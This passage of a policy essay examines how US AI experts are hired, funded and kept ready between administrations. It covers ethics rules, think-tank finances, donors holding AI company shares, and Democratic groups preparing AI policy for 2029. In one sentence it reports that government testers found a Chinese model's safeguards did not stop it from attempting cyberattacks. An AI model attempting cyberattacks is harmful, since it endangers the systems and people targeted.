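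There are also few qualified people to choose from. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration planned in February 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, which houses the testing centre. However many actually left, a president wanting to rebuild the centre in 2029 would have to look for experienced testers wherever they had gone, including AI companies.

A ban would hurt a Democratic administration more on model testing than on chip exports, because far fewer of the well-known former officials with expertise in testing are outside the companies. On chip exports, a Democratic president could choose among Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and others at think tanks, and manage without Chhabra, though former colleagues considered him unusually good at getting things done.

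It would also be hard to decide whom to ban. Vinh Nguyen works mainly for the Council on Foreign Relations but also advises Anthropic. A strict rule would exclude him, while a loose one would let him in only because he does less work for an AI company than the people it bans.

Republicans have generally not treated industry work as disqualifying. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Scott Kupor left Andreessen Horowitz to run the Office of Personnel Management. The Revolving Door Project also objects to these kinds of appointments, and Common Dreams has reported on its separate tracker of "AI villains" around the Trump administration.

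### Collin Burns

The most recent attempt to bring a well-known researcher from an AI company into government failed within days. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct its AI testing centre. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in a letter that the administration ousted Burns four days into the job (Khanna 2026). MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that he was ousted after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

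A Commerce official gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying the department decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the hiring process. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The two accounts are compatible, since the White House could have told the department to change direction.

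If the Post's report is right, Burns was excluded over a former employer's dispute with the president, which is a different problem from a conflict of interest. Progressives might not welcome this kind of exclusion. A Democratic president could do the same to a researcher from a company whose owner had backed Republicans.

The effect of Burns's removal is harder to judge. Fall had no comparable tie to Anthropic and still resigned after three months, so Burns might not have lasted either. The centre could still run tests without Burns. In July it and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the centre's leadership was changing every few months, and in August Khanna complained that it had no permanent director at a time of rapid Chinese progress.

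### What the ethics rules cover

American law lets officials join AI companies and later return to government, but it limits what they may do in each job. Headley (2026) explains in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* that former officials face lobbying restrictions that depend on their seniority and their involvement in a subject. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers, people entering government must normally stay out of matters involving clients they represented in the past year. A similar rule covers recent employers.

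| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract, grant or case in which they played a substantial part | In force |
| Cooling-off period | Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year; the highest-ranking face a broader two-year ban | In force, but the one-year bans on Biden's officials ended by January 2026 |
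| Recusal on entry | New officials stay out of specific matters involving a recent employer or client for a year | In force; agencies can allow exceptions |
| Financial conflicts | Officials may not work on matters that directly affect their own investments, so they must step aside, sell or get a waiver | In force |
| Biden's ethics pledge | Appointees stayed out of specific matters involving recent employers for two years, and accepted longer lobbying bans after leaving | Trump revoked it in January 2025 and had not replaced it by February 2026 |

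The permanent ban on former officials representing others before the government covers specific cases but not general policies. The testing agreement with Anthropic was a deal with one company, so Kelly can probably never represent Anthropic before the government on it. Chip export controls apply to a whole industry, so once Chhabra's cooling-off period ended, the ban wouldn't stop him from lobbying on the controls he helped design. Both could also advise colleagues behind the scenes from their first day, because these laws mainly restrict contact with the government on someone else's behalf.

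Suppose that in January 2029 a Democratic president makes a former Anthropic researcher director of the testing centre. She would probably have to sell her Anthropic shares, since nearly everything the centre does could affect their value, but the tax code lets officials postpone the capital gains tax on a sale that the government requires. She would stay out of Anthropic's cases until January 2030, so a deputy would have to handle Anthropic, one of the five companies whose agreements with the centre were public in 2026. But she could judge OpenAI's models straight away, even though finding a serious fault in one would help her former employer.

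The rules therefore deal fairly well with personal profit and with former officials who sell their access, but they do much less about divided loyalty. An official who is negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of its affairs, but one who merely hopes for an offer in three years doesn't have to. No rule applies to someone who sincerely came to share a company's views while working there.

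Enforcement is another weakness. Warren and her colleagues wrote to 16 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, about at least 21 former lobbyists whom the Trump administration had appointed or nominated to senior posts. They were concerned that some officials might have worked on their former clients' business despite the rules.

A Democratic president could require a stricter pledge, such as four years of recusal instead of one, or a promise not to return to the same company. But pledges have not lasted. In his first term Trump imposed a five-year lobbying ban on his appointees, then cancelled it as he left office. During the 2024 campaign he promised to work to stop federal employees from taking jobs at companies they regulate, and Headley rated that promise "Stalled". A restriction meant to outlast a president would have to come from Congress.

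## Who pays for experts out of power, and on what terms?

An AI company can pay a former official out of its revenue or in shares. Think tanks and advocacy groups rely mostly on gifts, and American tax law determines what kinds of work a gift can pay for.

### Charities and their sister organisations

Most of the think tanks that employ former officials are 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, which saves a rich donor roughly a third of the cost. In exchange, a charity may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying. Many charities choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which is 20% of a small budget and at most $1 million a year for a large one. For the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which spent $37.9 million in 2024, $1 million would be less than 3% of spending.

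This restricts a party's out-of-power experts less than it might seem, because lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. Drafting an executive order or advising an agency on a regulation doesn't count, and neither does testifying at a committee's written request. AFPI could therefore prepare the 298 executive orders that Brooke Rollins mentioned without using any of its lobbying allowance.

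The law also lets charities plan for a transition, as long as they don't help a candidate win. AFPI did so openly, paying Doug Hoelscher $237,014 in 2023 as chair "for the America First Transition", according to ProPublica's *America First Inc*. Heritage paid Paul Dans, the director of Project 2025, $295,079 the same year (ProPublica, *Heritage Foundation*). Heritage said it was preparing for the next conservative president, which left little doubt about the party but didn't name a candidate.

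A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby as much as it likes, and may work on elections as long as that isn't most of what it does. Donors get no tax deduction, but the public learns very little about them. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes a new group called Innovation Council Action, which said in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million promoting Donald Trump's AI agenda. The group doesn't have to name its donors, or report what it has raised until its annual tax return, so outsiders can't tell before then whether the $100 million exists. Direct election spending would appear in public records sooner, but almost three months after the announcement Transformer had found only a YouTube video with 15 views and no record of such spending.

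Many groups pair a charity, which can pay for research with tax-deductible gifts, with a sister organisation that lobbies. AFPI has America First Works, and Heritage has Heritage Action. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) set up FAI Action in March 2026 to work on energy and AI policy (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

A think tank and its sister lobbying organisation often share managers and money. Patrick Gaspard, who ran the Center for American Progress (CAP), received $31,883 of his pay from the CAP Action Fund in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Center For American Progress Action Fund*. CAP also gave the Action Fund $4.2 million that year (Kindora's *Center for American Progress*). A charity may make such a grant if the money pays only for work that the charity could have done itself. An AI expert can write a paper for one organisation and lobby for the other on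 the same day, provided that timesheets record the hours worked for each.

### What the tax filings reveal

The latest filings for most of these groups cover 2024, so they don't yet show how Democratic-aligned groups have fared since their party left the White House. The revenue figures below come from databases that compile the filings: Lucidodata (*The Heritage Foundation* and *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*), ProPublica (*The Foundation For American Innovation*), Siviq and Granted AI.

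| Organisation | Revenue in 2024 | Largest known institutional donors | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | $133.9 million | Diana Davis Spencer Foundation, $5 million; Sarah Scaife Foundation, $1.2 million (both 2024) | Lucidodata |
| AFPI | $51.1 million | Pentecost Foundation, $6.5 million; DonorsTrust, $4.7 million (both 2022–2024) | Siviq |
| CAP | $37.4 million | Freedom Together Foundation, $5 million; Foundation to Promote Open Society, $2 million (both 2024) | Granted AI |
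| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | $5.2 million | Open Philanthropy Action Fund, $2.9 million (2024) | Lucidodata |
| FAI | $5.1 million | Good Ventures, $423,500 (2024); Hewlett Foundation, $300,000 (2022) | ProPublica |

The public can't identify the people or companies that supplied more than three quarters of the America First Policy Institute's (AFPI) income. Grantable's *America First Policy Institute Inc* traces $26 million in grants to AFPI between 2021 and 2025, but AFPI took in about $116 million from 2021 to 2024 alone. Judging by the names, some donors also help govern AFPI. Mark Pentecost and David Herche sat on its board in 2023, and the Pentecost and Herche family foundations are among its three largest known funders.

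Even a named donor may be passing on other people's money. DonorsTrust, for example, is a donor-advised fund. People put money in, take the tax deduction at once and later recommend which non-profits should get it, anonymously if they wish. Its president, Lawson Bader, defends this privacy as part of philanthropic freedom for people of all political views. DonorsTrust gave AFPI more than $4.4 million in 2024, up from $159,200 the year before, according to NOTUS's *Trump-Aligned Groups Get Big Boost From ‘Dark Money’ Behemoth*. About half of the 2024 money was for general operations and the rest was for work on elections and veterans, with none earmarked for AI.

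The databases also omit grants that donors have published. Grantable's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists only three institutional donors to FAI, led by the Beth and Ravenel Curry Foundation with $250,000. It omits the two larger grants in the table, which appear on the donors' websites (Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* and the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation*). For Heritage, Granted AI lists $11.1 million from 42 foundations, a small fraction of Heritage's income in a single year.

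Reserves matter at least as much as revenue to a party that may be out of power for eight years. At the end of 2023 Heritage had net assets of $348 million, enough to cover more than three years of spending. FAI could have lasted about eleven months on its reserves at the end of 2024, and AFPI about seven. Of the groups in the table, only Heritage could keep its staff for nearly a whole presidential term without raising more money.

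### Coefficient Giving and AI risk

Nearly all the large donors above give for general purposes or for other causes. Money for AI risk comes mainly from a much smaller group of philanthropists. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what they gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
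| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, some grants may appear twice, and much of the money goes to technical research rather than to policy experts. Even so, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave nearly three quarters of the 2025 total, if that total includes the smaller funders the bulletin also lists. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026. Most of its money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures, though it has opened its funds to other donors, according to the Longterm Wiki.

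Some institutions depend heavily on this funder. Its advocacy arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, gave ARI $2.95 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. That was more than half of ARI's revenue. In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards and computing power, received a two-year grant of $11.5 million (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*). CSET, which the same funder started, publishes no separate tax return because it is part of Georgetown University.

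Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance describes the funder as nonpartisan and welcomes proposals from across the political spectrum, but these grants differ a good deal in size. ARI got $3 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, and its charitable sister, the Center for Responsible Innovation, got the same amount (Open Philanthropy). FAI, the right-leaning think tank, got $423,500 in July 2024 as an "exit grant", a final payment that lets a grantee adjust to losing a funder.

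Most of this money probably supports people whom a Democratic president would be more likely to appoint, although ARI has staff from both parties and a Republican president could hire from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Other money is reaching conservatives. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a campaign to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans. FAI has also begun training people while its party is in power, and twenty conservative policy professionals recently finished its eight-week AI course. FAI, the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute also run a network of almost 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. These programmes may be creating a pool of Republican experts for the 2030s.

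Coefficient's terms suit a research project better than an expert waiting for an election. Its initial grants are usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It sets a higher standard for general support, which lets a think tank keep people on between projects. It prefers established institutions and discourages new organisations with broad aims, so a Democratic version of AFPI would have been a poor candidate. The work must also bear on catastrophic risks, which includes model testing and the security of AI systems, but an official who had worked on algorithmic discrimination would need another donor.

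One possible funder is Humanity AI, a group of foundations that announced more than $18 million in grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants including $500,000 to hold technology companies accountable and $3 million to give communities a voice in how AI develops, neither of which would do much to keep a model tester employed.

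### Donors with shares in AI companies

Good Ventures now holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Some critics think this compromises everyone the foundation supports. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the charge in the Washington Examiner that September. Bass (2026) set out the argument most fully in a post on X:

1. The shares, worth about $500 million in early 2025, had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the foundation's portfolio.
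2. The foundation pays for many groups that warn about AI, and for organisations that fund METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.
3. These groups therefore can't afford to harm Anthropic, and METR can't judge its models independently.
4. As Anthropic grows, its allies have more money to spread alarm, which leads to rules that help Anthropic.

The first two steps rest on Bass's own figures, but a large stake and a large share of the field's funding are both plausible. The third step is much weaker because, by his numbers, the stake could lose half its value and still be worth over seven times what it was in early 2025, so one critical report would hardly threaten anyone's grant. The fourth makes the theory very hard to disprove, because Bass counts a grantee's warnings that AI is dangerous as helping Anthropic, just as praise would.

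Think tank fellows who write about Anthropic still have a conflict of interest, because they know who funds their salaries. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, Americans for Responsible Innovation promises to take no money from for-profit corporations and to operate independently of its donors. This policy rules out a donation from Anthropic but permits one from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares, which shows how hard the conflict is to avoid. The foundation could remove much of the conflict by selling the shares, but it would give up any further growth in their value.

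ARI does at least name its supporters, and Coefficient publishes most of its grants, so critics can trace this money. They can't do the same for most of AFPI's donors, whose names are not public.

A better objection is that the grants may all rise and fall together. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. If those shares fell, many watchdogs' budgets would shrink at the same time. The companies could also pay less to lure experts away, so think tanks would have less money but face less competition. In a boom, grants and salaries would both rise, and it is hard to say whether grants would keep up.

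The companies may soon fund such work more directly. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

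Anthropic promised that none of the fund's shares would pay for lobbying or political giving. But that promise doesn't rule out a fellowship at a charity, and the company says it might make large donations to traditional non-profits. The fund could pay for a former official to spend four years writing export rules or plans for testing Anthropic's models. Accepting the money would solve a think tank's funding problem, but it would also give critics a much simpler argument than Bass's.

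### The price of forty specialists

Suppose donors wanted to keep 40 AI specialists in Washington for the four years between inaugurations. The federal testing centre could afford roughly that number.

Published salaries give a fair idea of the cost. In 2024 FAI paid $255,126 to its senior economist, Samuel Hammond, $177,042 to its head of policy and $108,386 to its director of outreach. Senior fellows at Heritage earned between $258,000 and $314,000 in 2023. If ten of the specialists earn $250,000, twenty earn $175,000 and ten earn $110,000, their salaries come to $7.1 million a year.

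Think tanks also pay for benefits, offices, events and fundraising. The table adds these costs, using their ratio to pay in three groups' tax filings.

| Other costs in line with | Extra spending per $1 of pay | Cost per year | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAI (2024) | $0.97 | $14 million | $56 million |
| AFPI (2023) | $1.25 | $16 million | $64 million |
| Heritage (2023) | $1.68 | $19 million | $76 million |

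These totals leave out pay rises, support staff and the computing needed to test models. If salaries had to double to compete with AI companies, the cheapest version would cost about $21 million a year instead of $14 million.

Even at $14 million, the cost is nearly three times the annual revenue of FAI or ARI. It would take more than a third of CAP's 2024 income and about a tenth of Heritage's. The highest cost in the table would be less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving may give to AI safety in 2026.

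It would be cheaper to spread the specialists among universities and think tanks that already have offices and accountants, as Biden's former officials have largely done. Salaries and benefits alone would cost around $8 million a year, or $32 million over a four-year term. Donors have that much money, but it is harder to find one who will pay for people to stay available, because most grants pay for something the donor can read at the end.

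### The years before 2029

Someone hired on a two-year grant in January 2025 needs new funding in January 2027, and possibly again in January 2029 if the next president takes a few months to make appointments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant runs out around April 2027. Its donor may well renew it, but a specialist with a family and an offer from OpenAI might leave before the donor decides.

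CAP's revenue fell from $46.1 million in 2023 to $37.4 million in 2024. It had also spent more than it raised in both 2022 and 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for American Progress (CAP)*. But its Action Fund's revenue rose from $9.4 million to $22.4 million in 2024, so the two together took in more than the year before. Rather than giving less overall, donors seem to have moved their money towards advocacy in an election year, as they also did in 2020.

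AFPI's income followed a similar timeline. It raised $14.2 million in 2021, short of the $20 million it had planned to spend, and its largest increase came in 2024, when Trump was close to returning. If Democratic donors behave the same way, they will give the most in 2028. That is late for AI experts, many of whom chose between a think tank and a company in the first few months of 2025.

Democratic-aligned groups also face pressure from the government. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum directing the tax authorities to make sure no tax-exempt organisation was financing political violence. Think tanks that study AI have no obvious connection to such violence, but cautious donors may hold back until they know how widely officials will interpret the order, because gifts to a charity that loses its tax-exempt status are no longer deductible.

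Critics also target foreign donors. Sutherland (2026) told the House Ways and Means Committee that five foreign charities had spent almost $2 billion on American policy fights, litigation, research, lobbying and protests, mostly through 501(c)(3) groups. Several of the five are known for funding climate work, and none is a major AI funder. But the same complaint would easily apply to Macroscopic, which is Swiss and plans to give $100 million in 2026. ARI refuses money from outside the United States, which protects it from this complaint but narrows its choice of donors.

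Bass has also called for a congressional investigation of the AI groups. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees that could run one, so that threat should fade. But the tax authorities will still answer to Trump for another two years.

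## How are Democrats preparing to govern AI?

Since losing the White House, Democrats have started at least five groups that work on AI policy or the party's broader programme, three of which opened between July and September 2026. They mostly produce policy proposals and campaign messages. One has announced fellowships, but none has announced a personnel database.

| Group | Started | Who started it | Main product |
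|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight Institute | 2025 | Adam Jentleson, a former Senate aide | Policy research and advice on messages |
| House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy | December 2025 | Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader | A policy framework for House Democrats |
| American Innovation Policy Forum | July 2026 | Alex Roark, a Biden-era communications official | Policy recommendations, and fellows to present them |
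| Who Decides | September 2026 | Alex Bores, a New York legislator, and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff | A shared agenda for existing advocacy groups |
| Tomorrow Together | September 2026 | Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, political communications specialists | Campaign adverts and research on messages |

For most of this period, Democrats had little AI policy to show voters. In August 2026, less than three months before the midterms, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) argued that the party still hadn't set out a vision for AI. The delay was fairly normal, since parties don't usually write new platforms for midterm elections. But Democrats were trying to win both chambers of Congress, and if they succeeded, their committee chairs would need a plan by January.

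### The policy proposals

The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, was the first in the party to put its approach to AI in writing. It released "An Innovation Agenda" on 24 July 2025, the day after Donald Trump published his AI Action Plan. Axios (2025) described the agenda as an alternative roadmap for regulation and competition.

Searchlight has a broader purpose. Jentleson, who worked for Senators Harry Reid and John Fetterman and at the Center for American Progress (CAP), wants to move the party towards more popular positions on many subjects. This focus on public opinion could pull Searchlight's AI work away from severe risk and towards issues such as data centres. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of respondents opposed building an AI data centre in their area, whereas few voters can have a firm view on how the government should test a model for biological risks.

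Jeffries announced the House commission on 9 December 2025 and asked it to "develop policy expertise" with the technology industry, congressional committees and others. Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee lead it. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are also co-chairs because they were the senior Democrats on the House science committee and the energy and commerce committee. Every House Democrat could take part, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). Jeffries said that Republicans had abandoned an earlier bipartisan task force.

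In June 2026 Lieu promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year", the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported. The commission is therefore writing mainly for Congress. A president needs a different plan that lists which agency should issue which order in the first weeks, as Project 2025's playbook tried to do.

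The American Innovation Policy Forum is preparing for 2028. Roark worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Joe Biden, and a council of former senior Obama and Biden officials advises the group. Its staff planned to hold listening sessions around the country and use them to write recommendations for a national framework. Roark gave the example of a huge data centre in Utah, whose backers scaled back their announced plans after failing to involve local people. Axios didn't report the forum's budget or name any of the former officials. A council drawn from regulatory agencies may know little about what advanced models can do, even if it knows a great deal about writing rules.

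Bores came to AI policy through state politics. A former engineer at Palantir, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, and then ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him. He lost the primary, in which outside groups spent more than $40 million altogether.

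Who Decides had raised $10 million when it opened on 15 September, and Bores wants another $20 million in 2027, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). The group will work through organisations that Democrats already trust in 11 battleground states. It will help each to develop its own agenda instead of handing out a programme, and look for "a shared floor" that they can all support. Bores had seen this approach work in New York, where the RAISE Act needed a coalition of 55 organisations with quite different interests. A shared floor is useful for passing a law, but it is likely to leave out the technical questions on which only a few of the 55 would have an opinion, such as what counts as failing a safety test.

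Some of the most direct work on severe risk has come from the Center for American Progress. In late 2026 it proposed a joint select committee of House and Senate members on automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called the potential threat to the world significant and urgent enough to justify decisive action by Congress.

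In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) preferred a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government. She cited as precedents the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. She wanted some steps taken immediately, including embedding independent reviewers in AI companies, while the commission worked on the harder question of how government should organise itself.

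Congress can set up a joint committee by a resolution that President Trump doesn't have to sign. But a commission modeled on Baird's two precedents, both of which Congress created by law, would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Who helps to write the bills?

Two Democrats have also produced bills on advanced AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Transformer reported in December 2026 that both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

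It is unclear whether Biden's former officials or think tank staff helped draft either bill. If they did, their expertise was put to use before 2029, while their party was out of power. Congress publishes the names of a bill's sponsors but not of the people who advised them. A think tank's endorsement doesn't show that its staff helped, because groups often endorse bills they had no part in writing.

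Trahan's earlier work shows how much the choice of partners can affect a proposal. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The draft met opposition on both sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of trade unions, opposed the limit on state regulation. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported overriding state laws but wanted a different committee to write the bill.

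### The commission and its donors

Most criticism of the House commission has focused on its leaders. On the day Jeffries announced it, Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) placed them among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the technology industry, based on their shareholdings, campaign contributions and support for deregulation. The American Prospect (2025) saw the appointments as a signal to AI companies that Jeffries was open to their demands. He had travelled to Northern California that February to reassure technology executives about the party's intentions.

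In January 2026, 12 progressive groups asked Jeffries to appoint members with stronger records on protecting workers and consumers. Their letter, which the Revolving Door Project (2026) signed first, made several specific complaints:

- Gottheimer once worked for Microsoft and, according to Sludge, owned millions of dollars' worth of its shares. He had also introduced a bill to loosen the rules on banks' use of AI.
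- Lofgren had taken many donations from the industry and had sided with Google against an AI safety bill in California.
- Lieu had warned against regulating AI quickly.
- Foushee had reportedly helped write the New Democrats' "Innovation Agenda".

The groups were also worried about state laws. Gottheimer had said that House Democrats were not against federal bills overriding them if the bills had "appropriate carve-outs".

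The most recent attack concerned election money. On 13 September Jeffries told ABC that the commission would present "an aggressive framework" for Congress to act on. Four days later Goldstein (2026) responded in The Lever, an investigative newsroom, with *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. He reviewed campaign finance records and found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI executives, investors and super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). He thought the donors wanted to shape the party's AI policy, particularly if Democrats won a majority in November, which they did.

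The co-chairs say they spent months with unions, academics and civil society organisations as well as companies. In May three of them spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they met scientists, students, teachers and labour experts, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026). This answers the charge that they hear only from industry, but not Goldstein's point about money, because a politician who consults widely can still be influenced by whoever paid for the adverts.

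Their decisions are better evidence than their meetings, and they have made one important decision so far. When Trahan and Obernolte released their draft bill, which would have suspended state AI laws, the commission's three lead co-chairs refused to support it, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). This put them on the same side as the unions and ARI, contrary to what the critics had predicted in January.

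That decision is weak evidence, though, because turning down somebody else's bill five months before an election carries little political risk. The framework will be better evidence, especially how it treats state laws and whether it lets the government stop a release. If the co-chairs leave those powers out, Goldstein's explanation will be more plausible, though they may also just agree with the industry. Donors tend to support politicians who already share their views, so the money and the policy could go together without one having caused the other.

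In September 2025 the Chamber of Progress, an association funded by Apple, Google and other technology companies, began an effort to repair the relationship between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) describes the effort as preparation for Democratic wins in 2026 or 2028. It began a year before Bores or the founders of Tomorrow Together opened their groups.

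### Campaign messages

Tomorrow Together spent more on the midterms than most think tanks could spend on a year of AI research. Flaherty had run Biden's digital strategy, and Ganapathy had been a communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders. One Associated Press story used both "Tomorrow Together" and "Together Tomorrow", but the first is correct and is the name other news organisations use.

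The group's first campaign cost $4 million and attacked four House Republicans in close races who had backed a failed attempt to block state AI laws. Some adverts warned that chatbots could groom and manipulate children, while others mentioned data centres, lost jobs and "the end of the world". Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy" (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026). The group spent another $2.5 million on adverts against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). The two sums make up the $6.5 million that the Associated Press reported the group had spent on the midterms.

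In November the group announced a research project with an initial budget of $1.1 million. The project will mainly study how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Maddie Kriger, the chief program officer, also wants to be ready to act if there are worse AI incidents in the next year. A small think tank spends about $350,000 a year on each specialist, so the budget could fund a modest policy team of three for a year, but nothing the group has announced suggests that it wants one.

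Other groups pressure candidates more directly. In June 2026, technology workers and unions started the Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million super PAC, to counter more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In October, a progressive group called Guardrails Action told politicians to commit to safety rules or face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

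All this helps AI experts indirectly, because a politician who has promised voters that they will regulate AI will need somebody to explain how. But adverts also commit the party to positions before its experts have worked out whether they are practical. A candidate who wins by promising to stop "the end of the world" may be disappointed by a plan that only improves model testing.

### Fellows, but no list of names

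Of the five groups in the table, only the American Innovation Policy Forum has described a programme for individual experts. It planned to have its fellows brief members of Congress from autumn 2026. A fellow who does this for a year will learn what legislators ask and become known to their staff, which is much of what a transition team looks for in a junior candidate. The forum hasn't said that its fellows will work on model testing or export controls, and its early interest in data centres suggests many won't.

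A Democratic counterpart to Project 2025 would also need a vetted list of people to appoint. Searchlight works on policy and messaging, the House commission on a framework, Who Decides on coalitions and Tomorrow Together on campaigns. None of them has said it is recruiting or vetting future appointees. Someone else in the party may be doing so quietly, as the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) did with its transition work. Democrats have a particular reason to be discreet because they attacked Project 2025.

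Democrats also still have time to open a personnel database. Heritage opened its own to applicants in May 2023, 18 months before the presidential election, and the same point in the present cycle is May 2027. But Democrats need to start building the supply of qualified people sooner. If they search a database in 2027 for people who have tested an advanced model for the government, they may find very few, and some of those will work for AI companies.

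### Whose advice do the 2028 candidates want?

Likely presidential candidates took little part in the argument over severe AI risk until September 2026. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI company leaders to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

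On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Within about a day, at least 22 politicians had responded with calls for regulation, all but three of them Democrats. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) names several possible presidential candidates among them, including Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, Senators Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, and Representative Ro Khanna.

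Many of these politicians then sought advice. A week after the resignation, Bores told Fortune that "seven major presidential candidates" had contacted him since his election, as had 16 members of Congress since Coxon resigned. All of them were Democrats. The numbers are his own, he had a new organisation to promote, and contacting someone can mean a single phone call. Bores was a state legislator who had just lost a primary, but he had written an AI safety law, persuaded a governor to sign it and then campaigned on it, which hardly anyone who worked on AI in the Biden White House has done.

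Candidates have other advisers to choose from. Anthropic's new team offers to teach them about AI policy. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, has been telling Democrats that voters' fears about AI are growing and that the party should speak in a more "sci-fi register". Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, lead the bipartisan Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute host. The commission hopes to inform presidential platforms over the coming year, and invites companies and philanthropists to fund it.

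These advisers offer different things. Shor can tell a candidate which worries win votes, and Raimondo's commission can suggest what to do for people who lose their jobs. Anthropic knows a lot about models but also sells them. Former officials such as Ben Buchanan or Elham Tabassi could tell a candidate what the government can do about a dangerous model. They may already be advising candidates in private, since candidates rarely publish their advisers' names two years before an election.

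### Severe risk, jobs, data centres and corporate power

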